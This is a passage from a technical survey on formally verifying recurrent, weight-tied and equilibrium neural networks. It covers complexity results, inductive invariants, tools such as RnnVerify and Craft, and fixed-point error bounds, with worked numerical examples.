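Bournez and colleagues describe this rise in complexity as starting from polynomial time, and their theorem covers the other three levels. Polynomial time requires a fixed depth as well as a fixed number of passes. The unrolled graph then has a fixed number of ReLUs, so an algorithm can try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs and solve a linear program for each. If the depth can vary, the problem is NP-complete even for one pass through a width-4 network.

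For a problem in NP, a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is a starting state that leads to Acc. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them. If the number of passes is written in unary, the query grows in proportion to it, so 1,000 passes take a thousand marks. Binary needs only ten digits for 1,000, so a short query can specify a very large number of passes. This raises the difficulty to NEXP, the counterpart of NP for exponential time, which contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. With no limit on the number of passes, the query is as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops.

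### Why four neurons are enough

The proof turns any Turing machine into a width-4 network whose passes carry out the machine's steps. A Turing machine is a simple model of a general-purpose computer. It has a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

The network has to store half of the tape in a single number. Bournez and colleagues use an older encoding that writes the tape in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, so the tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or 31/64. A number whose first digit is 1 is at most 1/2, and a number whose first digit is 3 is at least 3/4. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, but a continuous function can tell these numbers apart by changing its value only between 1/2 and 3/4. Binary digits don't work, because reading the first one requires a function that jumps at 1/2, and because 0.0111… and 0.1000…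 are the same number but represent different tapes. To move the head by one cell, the network removes the first digit of one number and multiplies the rest by 4.

One coordinate of the state holds the tape to the left of the head, another holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and a third stores intermediate results. However, a convex region also contains numbers with the digits 0 and 2, which do not encode any tape. If the simulation starts from one of these numbers, it could reach Acc by accident.

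The fourth coordinate prevents this. Before each simulated step, the network computes an error that is zero if the next digit is 1 or 3 and positive otherwise. The fourth coordinate stores the largest error so far, and Acc requires it to be zero, so a run reaches Acc only if it matches a real run of the machine that ends in acceptance. The problem is undecidable even when Init is a single starting state, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to cover many inputs.

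### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a verifier that is sound and settles every unbounded query about every weight-tied ReLU network. The problem remains even if approximate answers are allowed. Bournez and colleagues show that, for networks with outputs between 0 and 1 and no limit on the steps, no algorithm can always approximate the worst-case output to within less than 1/4.

A program can eventually find any violation that exists by trying more and more starting states and step counts, but no sound program can prove every true safety property. If one could, running it alongside the search for violations would settle every query, which is impossible.

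Sound proofs for particular networks are still possible despite these results. The networks in the theorem are also unusual. Every move of the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an error of size δ grows to about 4ᵏδ after k passes, and the simulation works only in exact arithmetic. A deployed model has finitely many possible states, so an algorithm could in principle check them all, although even four 32-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ combinations.

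Bournez and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. They expect bounded queries to be easier for blocks that never increase distances, but haven't proved it. For smooth activations such as tanh and GELU, they prove NP-completeness at width 6 when the query allows a small tolerance and its step limit is written in unary. Their results don't cover softmax or attention, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to tiny recursive models that use self-attention.

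### Three conditions on a single pass

An inductive invariant turns a claim about unlimited passes into claims about one pass. As before, f is the block and g is the layer that reads the answer from the state. For a set of states I, the verifier has to prove three conditions:

- **Start:** I contains every starting state.
- **Step:** if z is in I and x is a permitted input, then f(z, x) is in I.
- **Output:** if z is in I, then g(z) has the right class.

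Each of these queries contains at most one copy of the block, so an ordinary feedforward verifier can answer it, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on how many steps the model runs.

The step condition lets x change between passes, which makes the condition stricter than necessary for equilibrium models and tiny recursive models. For these models, a set of pairs (x, z) may work where a set of states alone doesn't.

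An example from Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, shows how much an invariant can gain. A small recurrent network reads two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 at every step, starts with z = 0, and computes

z ← ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z).

With intervals, the first inner ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. But z is always 0, because x₂ − x₁ is never larger than x₁ + x₂. The set containing only z = 0 is therefore an invariant. The verifier can prove the step condition by splitting the first inner ReLU into two cases. With z = 0, the expression inside the outer ReLU is −(x₁ + x₂) if x₂ ≤ x₁, and −2x₁ otherwise. Neither is positive, so z stays at 0 for any number of steps.

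### An octagon where boxes fail

The two-dimensional block used to illustrate unrolling needs a better-shaped set. Write z₁ and z₂ for the deviations of p and q from 10, their value at the fixed point. As long as both ReLUs are active, one pass computes

z₁ ← 0.7(z₁ − z₂) and z₂ ← 0.7(z₁ + z₂).

A square box around the fixed point can't be invariant, because its image is 1.4 times as wide along each axis. A box with unequal sides a and b can't be invariant either. Its image is 0.7(a + b) wide along both axes, so to fit inside the box, 0.7(a + b) must be at most a and at most b. Adding these two requirements gives 1.4(a + b) ≤ a + b, which is impossible.

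A much larger box is invariant, because the ReLUs cut off negative values. If p is between 0 and 34 and q is between 0 and 66, the next p is at most 0.7·34 + 10 = 33.8 and the next q is at most 0.7·34 + 0.7·66 − 4 = 66. This proves that the state stays bounded, but not that it stays near 10.

A small regular octagon does work. It is the set

|z₁| ≤ r, |z₂| ≤ r, |z₁ + z₂| ≤ √2·r and |z₁ − z₂| ≤ √2·r,

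with r = 0.1·√2, or about 0.1414, so that √2·r = 0.2.

The start box has half-width 0.1, so its points satisfy the limits on z₁ and z₂, and z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ are at most 0.2 in absolute value. The start condition therefore holds. For the step condition, the new z₁ is 0.7 times the old difference and the new z₂ is 0.7 times the old sum, so both are at most 0.14 in absolute value. The new sum is 1.4z₁ and the new difference is −1.4z₂, so both are at most 0.198 in absolute value. All four values are within the octagon's limits. Both ReLUs are active because their inputs are at least 9.86.

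Both coordinates therefore stay within 0.1415 of 10 after any number of passes.

Lowering the limit on |z₁| and |z₂| to 0.14, while keeping 0.2 for the sum and difference, gives an even tighter invariant. The new coordinates are at most 0.7·0.2 = 0.14, and the new sum and difference are at most 1.4·0.14 = 0.196. The 0.14 bound is exact because a corner of the start box reaches a deviation of 0.14 after one pass.

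A verifier has to use the diagonal limits when it checks the step condition. If it replaced the octagon with the box around it, its bound on the new z₁ would be 0.198, and the check would fail. CROWN's backward pass returns the linear function 0.7z₁ − 0.7z₂, and the verifier must solve a small linear program to find that function's extremes over the octagon.

### Bounds that depend on the time step

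Choosing an invariant by hand is impractical for a network with many memory units. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz automated the search for invariants in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. Their running example has a single neuron with memory, which at each step adds an input between −3 and 3 to the value stored at the previous step, then applies a ReLU. The stored value starts at 0, and the task is to prove that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps.

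The method removes the loop by turning the memory unit into an ordinary input m. It adds another input, t, for the time step. The result, called a snapshot network, is a feedforward stand-in with only one more neuron than the original. The invariant then limits m according to the time:

m ≤ 3(t − 1), with t between 1 and 5.

A feedforward verifier checks whether the snapshot network's output can reach 16 under these limits. Since m is at most 12 and the new input at most 3, the output is at most 15, which proves the property.

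The verifier must also prove that the limit on m is an invariant. At t = 1 the stored value is 0, as required. If m ≤ 3(t − 1) at step t, the next stored value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the limit for step t + 1. The verifier checks this implication with another query about the snapshot network.

The snapshot network over-approximates the recurrent one. At step t of any real run, the invariant guarantees that the stored value is within its limits, so the snapshot query allows the same values of m, t and the input, and produces the same output. Any violation in the recurrent network would therefore also appear in the snapshot query. But the query also allows stored values that no input sequence can produce, and even fractional values of t, so a violation in the snapshot network may be spurious.

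### Guessing and strengthening the invariant

The tool, RnnVerify, looks for lower and upper limits of the form α(t − 1) on each memory unit. With one memory unit, a binary search can find the best slope α for the upper limit. The search raises α if the step condition fails, because the limit is too tight, and lowers α if the condition holds but the limit is too loose to prove the property. It stops when it has proved the property or when the remaining range for α is very small.

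When a layer has several memory units, their limits depend on each other. Jacoby and colleagues give an example in which the limit 8(t − 1) on one unit is provable as long as the other unit is always 0. But the other unit can become positive, and raising the slope of its limit to 2 makes the limit on the first unit unprovable.

RnnVerify therefore chooses all the slopes in a layer together by solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It solves for the tightest limits that satisfy the step condition. If these are too loose to prove the property, RnnVerify adds constraints that force tighter slopes and tries again. For networks with several recurrent layers, it uses the limits of earlier layers to find those of later ones. The feedforward verifier Marabou then checks each proposed invariant.

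### Timings and results

Jacoby and colleagues compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify, a tool that unrolls the network, on a small speaker-recognition network. RnnVerify finished a query with 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

They then tested RnnVerify on six larger networks of about 220 neurons each, using 25 voice samples and every time limit from 2 to 20 steps. This gave 2,850 queries, each allowing a change of up to 0.01 in every input coordinate at every step. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%), with a median time of 5.39 seconds. The other 931 were inconclusive.

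The success rate depended heavily on the number of memory units. The table gives the number of proofs out of 25 for four of the time limits:

| Memory units per recurrent layer | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

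The two networks with two memory units per layer account for 950 of the 1,919 proofs. For the network with eight, RnnVerify proved only 64 of 475 queries. Long runs were no longer slow to analyse, but the invariants were often too weak to prove anything about those runs.

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline over time to the linear limits, which keep growing although the stored values usually don't. Linear limits can also grow too slowly. In the two-dimensional block, interval half-widths that start at 0.1 must grow by a factor of 1.4 at every pass while both ReLUs are active, and no linear limit can keep up with that for more than three passes.

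The proofs also establish less than full robustness. Each query compared the highest-scoring speaker only with the runner-up, although the networks distinguish 20 speakers. Because the limits grow with t, each proof must also set a maximum time step. With this method, long runs take little computation to analyse, but a proof for an unlimited run would need limits that stop growing.

### Recurrent agents in uncertain environments

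A recurrent agent is a controller with a memory of earlier observations. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) presents a method for verifying such agents in environments that may respond to the same action in several ways.

For a run of k steps, the method describes the possible states exactly as a mixed-integer linear program. For each ReLU, a binary variable records whether it is active. Each step's constraints refer to those of the previous step, so the method can build them recursively without first unrolling the network. A solver then decides whether every possible state satisfies the property. This check is sound and complete for ReLU networks in environments that linear constraints can describe.

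For runs of unlimited length, the property to prove is that the environment's state always stays in a safe set C. The method computes the actions the agent could take after any sequence of observations from C, then checks whether every such action keeps the state in C when taken from a state in C. If so, a run that starts in C never leaves it.

This check is sound but incomplete, because it tests only C itself as an invariant for the environment. In the two-dimensional block, for example, let C be the box in which both coordinates are within 0.15 of 10. The check fails because one pass moves a corner of C to a deviation of 0.21, yet the octagon proves that no run from the start box ever leaves C.

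Hosseini and Lomuscio reported no experiments in their short paper, but Hosseini and colleagues later timed the 2023 bounded method on a simulated lunar lander. The controller had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, and they checked whether the lander's tilt was below π/30 at a given step. At step 5, unrolling took 8,649 seconds and the bounded method took 77.7. At step 10, unrolling exceeded the 10,000-second limit, while the bounded method took 1,392 seconds.

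Hosseini and colleagues reduced the last figure to 396 seconds by running bound propagation first. Its intervals show that some ReLUs are always active or always inactive, which removes 0-or-1 variables from the program. Bound propagation by itself settled only the queries for the first two steps and one of the three queries for step 3.

### Searching for an invariant from both ends

Hosseini and colleagues also replaced the single candidate C with a search. The search starts from the initial states and adds those reachable after one step, then two, and so on. If a step adds no new states, the collected states form an invariant, and the search has already checked the property on them.

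In the two-dimensional example, an exact search would stop after two passes, because every state reached after the second pass lies inside the start box. The invariant would be the start box together with its tilted image after one pass. An interval search would never stop, because each box is larger than the previous one.

A parallel search starts from all possible states and applies the step repeatedly. If every state remaining after k steps satisfies the property, then the property holds from step k onwards for any starting state, and only the first k steps need a separate check.

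They tested the search on controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart, using a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. The property to prove was that the pole's angle and the cart's position stay within given limits forever. For a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, the search proved this at all four angle limits tested, taking at most 12 seconds for each. For a controller with a single layer of 16 neurons, it found violations in under three seconds. All these results required the exact MILP method, so they show that proofs for any number of steps are possible for small recurrent controllers, but not that bound propagation alone can find them.

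### What a failed search means

Failing to find an invariant doesn't show that the property is false. Whenever a property holds at every step, an invariant exists, because the set of all states the model reaches is itself an invariant. But the search may still fail because that set has no simple description, the verifier's bounds are too loose to confirm the step condition, or time runs out.

In the cart experiments, for a controller with one layer of 32 neurons, the search found an invariant for the angle limit π/40 in 41.3 seconds but timed out for the looser limit π/30. A controller that keeps the pole within π/40 also keeps it within π/30, so the timeout reflects a limitation of the search and not a fault in the controller.

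A counterexample to the step condition doesn't prove a violation either, because it is a state in the candidate set that the block sends outside the set, and the model may never reach that state. The corner that leaves the box of half-width 0.15 is 0.21 from the fixed point, and no run from the start box gets more than 0.142 away. To disprove the property, the verifier needs a complete run from a permitted starting state to a wrong answer. This is also why Hosseini and colleagues' verifier returns "unknown" when bound propagation finds a possible violation, and "false" only when the exact method finds an actual violation.

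After a failed search, the verifier can try a richer family of sets or verify only a fixed number of steps. Zhang and Xu (2026) take the second approach in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*. They compute the exact set of reachable states at each step up to a chosen limit, using CROWN to identify unstable ReLUs. Each unstable ReLU adds a binary variable, so the description grows with the number of steps. If the user caps the number of these variables, the method relaxes the remaining ReLUs, which makes the sets larger but keeps them sound.

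Another option is to measure how often an agent fails. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as the volume of feasible hidden states that lead to a violation. Computing the volume exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, so estimating it is more practical for most networks. An estimate can show that violations are rare, but it can't replace an invariant for proving that none exist.

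## Verifying the fixed point of an equilibrium model

An inductive invariant covers a model after every pass. An equilibrium model needs less, because only the fixed point affects its answer. The block is typically a single layer, and the fixed point is a state z that satisfies

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

where σ is an activation such as ReLU and the matrix U feeds the input x into the state. A linear output layer computes the class scores from z. The verifier has to enclose every z that solves this equation for some permitted x, then show that every state in the enclosure gives the right class.

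### Conditions for a unique fixed point

The fixed-point equation may have no solution, or several. For example, a single neuron with z = ReLU(2z + x) has no fixed point when x = 1, because 2z + 1 is larger than z for every z ≥ 0. When x = −1 it has two, 0 and 1, so the model's output depends on where the solver starts.

A contraction has neither problem. If the block multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a factor L below one, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated passes converge to it from any start. ReLU and tanh never increase distances, so the block is a contraction whenever ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W stretches a vector, is below one. In the two-dimensional block used to illustrate unrolling, ‖W‖ is 0.99, so the block is only just a contraction.

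A maximum norm with suitable weights on the coordinates gives another test. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) proves that the fixed point exists and is unique if the spectral radius of |W| is below one, because the block is then a contraction in that norm. Every feedforward network passes this test when its layers are stacked into one state. Each layer feeds only later ones, so the spectral radius is zero however large the weights are. The two-dimensional block fails because the spectral radius of its |W| is 1.4.

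Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, use a condition that allows much larger weights. For some m > 0, it requires

vᵀWv ≤ (1 − m)‖v‖² for every vector v.

Equivalently, the symmetric part of W, (W + Wᵀ)/2, has no eigenvalue above 1 − m. The rest of W, its antisymmetric part, contributes nothing to vᵀWv and can be as large as one likes. In the two-dimensional block the symmetric part is 0.7 times the identity, so m = 0.3. Any W with ‖W‖ < 1 meets the condition with m at least 1 − ‖W‖. To keep the condition true throughout training, Winston and Kolter write the weights as

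W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

and train A and B instead of W. The two-dimensional block has this form with A = 0.

Under the monotone condition the fixed point is unique, but plain iteration may not find it. The neuron z = ReLU(−4z + 5) has the fixed point 1, yet passes that start at 0 alternate between 5 and 0 forever. Winston and Kolter therefore use solvers that do converge. Forward-backward splitting damps each step:

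z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)).

With α = 0.2, the neuron reaches 1 in one step. This solver converges if α is small enough, specifically below 2m/‖I − W‖², which is 0.4 for the neuron. Peaceman-Rachford splitting converges for every positive α and usually needs fewer steps, but it requires the inverse V = (I + α(I − W))⁻¹. For ReLU it amounts to iterating

u ← (2V − I)|u| + 2αV(Ux + b)

and reading off z = ReLU(u).

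General equilibrium models come with neither guarantee. Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, redesigned a large image model so that its block is a contraction. One obstacle was group normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation of a group of values. When that deviation is near zero, the division can stretch differences by up to |γ|/√ε, where γ is a learned scale and ε is a small constant in the denominator. This is about 316|γ| for ε = 10⁻⁵. Sato and Iiduka dropped the division, capped the norm of each convolution and replaced residual sums with weighted averages. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the new model ran up to 4.75 times faster, with a minor drop in accuracy.

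### Intervals with a fixed point of their own

The most direct way to enclose the fixed points is to run IBP on the block again and again until the intervals stop changing. If every neuron stays active and each input coordinate can move by ε, the final half-widths r satisfy r = |W|r + |U|ε𝟏, where 𝟏 is a vector of ones. Solving for r gives

r = (I − |W|)⁻¹|U|ε𝟏.

*Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* (Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the spectral radius of |W| is below one, the iteration converges and its limit encloses the fixed points. Calafiore and El Ghaoui derive the same expression as a bound on how far the fixed point can move, and this bound doesn't require the neurons to be active.

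Davydov and colleagues also give a better version based on a damped update. With enough damping, a neuron's own previous value enters with a coefficient that is never negative, so the verifier can keep the sign of W's diagonal entries. The condition becomes

Wᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (ηⱼ/ηᵢ)|Wᵢⱼ| < 1 for every neuron i,

for some choice of positive weights η. The neuron with W = −4 passes this test but fails the one on |W|. Whenever both versions apply, the damped one gives bounds at least as tight.

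The two-dimensional block fails both tests. Suppose its two ReLUs also receive an input x, with U = I, where x is any vector of length at most 0.1, so each coordinate of x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Starting from the fixed point (10, 10), the interval half-widths are 0.1, 0.24, 0.436 and so on, growing by more than 40% per pass. The intervals keep widening until the ReLUs cut off negative values, and finally settle at 0 to 33.7 for p and 0 to 65.6 for q. This enclosure is sound but useless, since the true fixed point moves by at most 0.131.

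One remedy is to train the model to keep its intervals narrow. Wei and Kolter's *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) applied IBP training to equilibrium models, and CerDEQ (2022) also trained such models for certified robustness. Davydov and colleagues object that the iteration in Wei and Kolter's method converges only under strong conditions, which limit what the model can represent. Their own method enforces the weaker diagonal condition during training. Its loss combines the ordinary classification loss with the loss on the worst scores that the interval fixed point allows.

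They compared equilibrium models of 100 neurons (89,710 parameters) with five-layer feedforward networks (93,200 parameters) on MNIST, averaging each accuracy over five trained networks. At ε = 0.1, the equilibrium models reached a verified accuracy of 83.13%, compared with 79.26% for the feedforward networks trained with IBP. The equilibrium models kept 85.84% accuracy under a PGD attack, which is an upper limit on their robust accuracy, so the accuracy verified with interval bounds is less than three points below that limit.

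This comparison favors equilibrium models only over small feedforward networks whose hidden layers narrow from 100 neurons to 25. The larger feedforward networks that Gowal and colleagues trained had a lower verified error on MNIST, even at a perturbation three times as large.

### Enclosing the fixed points with the solver's own steps

Intervals don't capture how neurons depend on each other, but a more precise kind of set can. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023) built a verifier called Craft on this idea in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*. Abstract interpretation is the general theory of running a program on sets of states instead of single states, and IBP is one instance of it.

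For a program with a loop, the standard method collects every state the loop can pass through. After each pass, it joins the old and new sets by replacing them with a single set that contains both, and it stops when a pass adds nothing. The result covers all intermediate states, not just the fixed points. Joining also adds states that belong to neither set, since the method can rarely represent their union exactly.

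Müller and colleagues illustrate the loss with a two-neuron model:

W = [[−4, −1], [1, −4]], U = [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], b = 0.

The model chooses class 1 if z₁ − z₂ is positive. For inputs within 0.05 of (0.2, 0.5) in each coordinate, the true value of z₁ − z₂ lies between 0.015 and 0.062. The standard method returned an interval that contains 0, even with the first two passes left out of the join. Damped intervals avoid joins but give −0.012 to 0.088, because they do not record that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same x. Craft proved that z₁ − z₂ is positive.

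Craft applies one solver step to a whole set S of states, for all permitted inputs at once, and obtains a set S′ that contains every possible result. If S′ lies inside S, then S′ contains the fixed point for every permitted input. When the real solver starts from a state in S with any permitted input x, its first step lands in S′, and because S′ lies inside S, every later step does too. The solver converges to the fixed point for x, and S′ is closed, so the fixed point is also in S′.

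This is the step condition for an inductive invariant without the start condition. S need not contain the deployed solver's starting state, because the solver reaches the same fixed point from anywhere. The argument requires a unique fixed point and a solver that converges to it. For the neuron z = ReLU(2z − 1), one step maps every state in [0, 0.4] to 0. This interval passes the containment test but misses the second fixed point at 1. A recursive model without a convergence guarantee therefore can't omit the start condition.

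The first enclosure is often loose, so Craft applies further solver steps to tighten it. A solver step maps each fixed point to itself, so the image of any set containing the fixed points also contains them. The new set is therefore an enclosure even if it is not a subset of the previous one. For forward-backward splitting, Craft can change the damping between steps in this phase.

### Choosing a set that is cheap to compare

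Craft must be able to test its sets for containment after every step. Zonotopes, the rotatable polytopes that CORA uses, track dependence between neurons well, but each unstable ReLU adds an error term, so a zonotope's description grows from pass to pass. Deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, and a known approximate test takes on the order of p⁶ operations for p neurons.

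Müller and colleagues introduced the CH-Zonotope, which combines a skewed box with an ordinary one:

{Aν + diag(b)η + a : every entry of ν and η is between −1 and 1}.

Here a is the centre, A is an invertible p × p matrix, and the vector b (not the bias) holds the half-widths of the ordinary box. Whenever the description has grown, Craft re-expresses all the error terms in p fixed directions, taken from a principal component analysis of the old terms. This makes the set slightly larger but keeps its description at the same size. To check whether a second set, with A′, b′ and a′, fits inside the first, Craft tests whether every entry of

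|A⁻¹A′|𝟏 + |A⁻¹diag(max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b))|𝟏

is at most 1. The first term measures how far the new error terms reach in the old directions. The second adds whatever the old box can't absorb, including the movement of the centre. The test takes about p³ operations when the number of error terms is proportional to p. For 100 neurons, p³ is a million and p⁶ a trillion. It is sound but incomplete.

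The choice of solver matters as much as the choice of set. Craft normally looks for containment with Peaceman-Rachford steps and switches to forward-backward steps for tightening. In the two-dimensional block, no amount of damping makes forward-backward steps work with intervals, because the half-widths grow by a factor of 1 + 0.4α at every step. For Peaceman-Rachford splitting with α = 1.313, the matrix 2V − I rotates by 90 degrees and scales lengths by 0.659. A box rotated by 90 degrees is still a box, so the intervals avoid the wrapping effect and their half-widths converge to 0.64.

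### What Craft certified

Müller and colleagues tested Craft on monotone equilibrium models, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. The "Withstood PGD" column in the table gives an upper limit on what any sound verifier could prove. The time is the average per correctly classified image.

| Model and state size | ε | Correct | Withstood PGD | Certified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
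| MNIST, 40 | 0.05 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, 87 | 0.05 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 15.8 |
| MNIST, 200 | 0.05 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 648 | 0.05 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 2/255 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 800 | 2/255 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 |

Craft found an enclosure of the fixed points for all 100 images in every row, so the failures came from enclosures that were too loose to determine the class. The convolutional models were the easiest to certify despite their larger states. Müller and colleagues call this surprising but don't explain it.

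The strongest earlier verifier, SemiSDP, relaxes the problem to a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. It could handle at most 87 neurons. On the 87-neuron model at ε = 0.05, it certified 24 images in about 600 seconds each, while Craft certified 30 in under 16 seconds. At ε = 0.01 both certified nearly all the images, but SemiSDP took 1,388 seconds and Craft took 1.4. At ε = 0.1 neither certified any, although eight images withstood the attack.

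That last result contrasts with the 83% that Davydov and colleagues reported at the same ε using plain intervals. The main difference is in the models. They trained theirs to have narrow intervals, while only eight of the 100 images were candidates for a proof on Craft's 87-neuron model.

Müller and colleagues also removed parts of Craft one at a time on that model at ε = 0.05. With ordinary boxes alone, Craft found all 100 enclosures, in 0.38 seconds each, but certified no images. Craft also enlarges the set before each step, because a loose set shrinks more easily under the solver than a tight one. Without this enlargement, it found only 50 of the 100 enclosures and certified nine images.

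Using only forward-backward steps produced apparent certificates for 26 images, but these were not proofs. Containment succeeded only at values of α outside the range in which the solver is guaranteed to converge, and the theorem doesn't apply without that guarantee.

Craft can also serve as the bounding step in branch and bound. Müller and colleagues trained a 100-neuron model on a table of collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, then split the whole input space into regions and tried to certify the model's advice in each. They succeeded for 82.8% of the relevant space. In a slice they plotted, most of the uncertified areas lay along the boundaries between recommendations, as expected. They also found a small uncertified pocket surrounded by regions where the model provably recommends a strong right turn.

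### A bound from the monotone parameter

The monotone condition gives a bound without any iteration. Let Δx be a change in the input and Δz the resulting change in the fixed point. The input to the activation changes by Δv = WΔz + UΔx. For an activation whose slope is always between 0 and 1, each neuron satisfies

(Δzᵢ)² ≤ Δzᵢ Δvᵢ.

Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification*, list this inequality among the ways to encode ReLU in a quadratic program. Summing over the neurons and using the monotone condition gives

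‖Δz‖² ≤ ΔzᵀWΔz + ΔzᵀUΔx ≤ (1 − m)‖Δz‖² + ‖Δz‖‖U‖‖Δx‖,

and therefore ‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m)‖Δx‖. The factor ‖U‖/m is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how strongly the model can amplify any change in its input.

For a contraction, the corresponding bound is ‖U‖/(1 − L), which is never smaller than the monotone bound when L = ‖W‖. In the two-dimensional block, for an input change of length 0.1, the contraction bound is 0.1/(1 − 0.98995) = 9.95 and the monotone bound is 0.1/0.3 = 0.333. The contraction bound is much looser because it allows for W pushing the state straight outwards by 99% of its length on every pass, whereas W also turns the state, so successive pushes partly cancel. Damping tightens the contraction bound by taking some of this turning into account. With α = 0.5, one damped step contracts by a factor of 0.919 and passes on half the input change, so the bound is 0.05/0.081, or about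 0.62. As α approaches zero, the bound approaches 0.333.

The second column of the next table repeats the comparison with the factor in W changed from 0.7 to 0.4 and b changed to (10, 2), so the fixed point stays at (10, 10). The interval rows give the half-width for each coordinate, and the other rows give distances.

| Method | Factor 0.7 | Factor 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, plain passes | 0 to 33.7 and 0 to 65.6 | 0.5 |
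| Intervals, Peaceman-Rachford | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Contraction | 9.95 | 0.230 |
| Monotone condition | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Exact | 0.131 | 0.139 |

The monotone bound does well here partly because the example measures the input change by its Euclidean length. Robustness queries usually limit each pixel separately. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a change of 0.05 in every pixel has length 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, and a Lipschitz bound must allow for changes of that length in every direction. The Lipschitz constant must also hold for all inputs, including those where the model is most sensitive, whereas Craft bounds the fixed points only for inputs near one image.

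Müller and colleagues report that methods based on Lipschitz bounds certified far fewer images than Craft. One such method, from the same work as SemiSDP, certified no images on the 87-neuron model at ε = 0.05. Lipschitz bounds take almost no computation once m is available, so they remain useful as a first check or for small perturbations measured by length.

### The gap between the fixed point and the computed answer

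Müller and colleagues consider a certificate for the true fixed point stronger than one for a computed state, because it doesn't depend on a particular solver. But the proof also needs a bound on the solver's error to cover the output the model actually returns.

Let ẑ be the returned state and f one undamped pass through the block. The residual ‖ẑ − f(ẑ)‖ measures how far one more pass would move the state. If f is a contraction with factor L, then

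‖ẑ − z\*‖ ≤ ‖ẑ − f(ẑ)‖ + ‖f(ẑ) − f(z\*)‖ ≤ residual + L‖ẑ − z\*‖,

so the error is at most residual/(1 − L). A residual of 0.001 with L = 0.9 gives an error of at most 0.01. If the weights that compute the difference between two class scores form a vector of length 2, that difference can be off by 0.02. A proof for the true fixed point then covers the computed answer as long as the proved margin is larger than 0.02.

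When L is close to one, a small residual does not guarantee a small error. In the two-dimensional block, a residual of 0.001 allows an error of almost 0.1. For a monotone model, the error is at most (1 + ‖W‖/m) times the residual, by the same argument as the Lipschitz bound, which gives 0.0043.

The solver's stopping rule may not measure this residual. Winston and Kolter's forward-backward algorithm stops when the last step is small relative to the state. If all neurons are active, a damped step is α times the residual, so with α = 0.1 a step of 0.001 means a residual of 0.01. Rounding adds further error, which the residual must include.

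*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026), a September preprint, uses the contraction bound as one part of a broader method for certifying the computed state. The method starts from an input whose fixed point is available and moves the input in small steps towards the one of interest. After each step, it computes the new state by correcting the previous one. Bounds on the block's derivatives guarantee that the correction stays on the same curve of fixed points. The method returns either a state within 2⁻ᵇ of the selected fixed point, where b is the requested number of bits, or "inconclusive". If the required bounds are moderate, the computation grows only polynomially with b. Borisevich shows that a version of the method also covers contractions, monotone models and the weighted maximum norms, given suitable bounds on the solver and its arithmetic.

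The framework also handles models with several fixed points. Borisevich's example is a single neuron, z = tanh(2z + x), which has three fixed points when x is between about −0.53 and 0.53. At either end of this range, two of them merge and the slope of the update is exactly 1, so no contraction argument can work there. The method follows the curve of fixed points past the merger by letting x reverse direction. The equation doesn't determine which branch counts as the model's answer, so the user has to choose one. A robustness query would need the same choice.

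Borisevich certifies the accuracy of a state, not robustness. The path covers only a single line of inputs, while a robustness query covers a box with as many dimensions as the image has pixels. "Certified training" here means fitting the model's predictions on a fixed batch to within 2⁻ᵇ of their targets. Unlike IBP training, it places no condition on nearby inputs. The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked the mathematical core, but the user must still supply a starting fixed point and bounds on the length and sharpness of the path. Borisevich leaves open how to construct such certificates efficiently for a broad family of equilibrium models.

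## Benchmark experiments on unrolled recurrent networks

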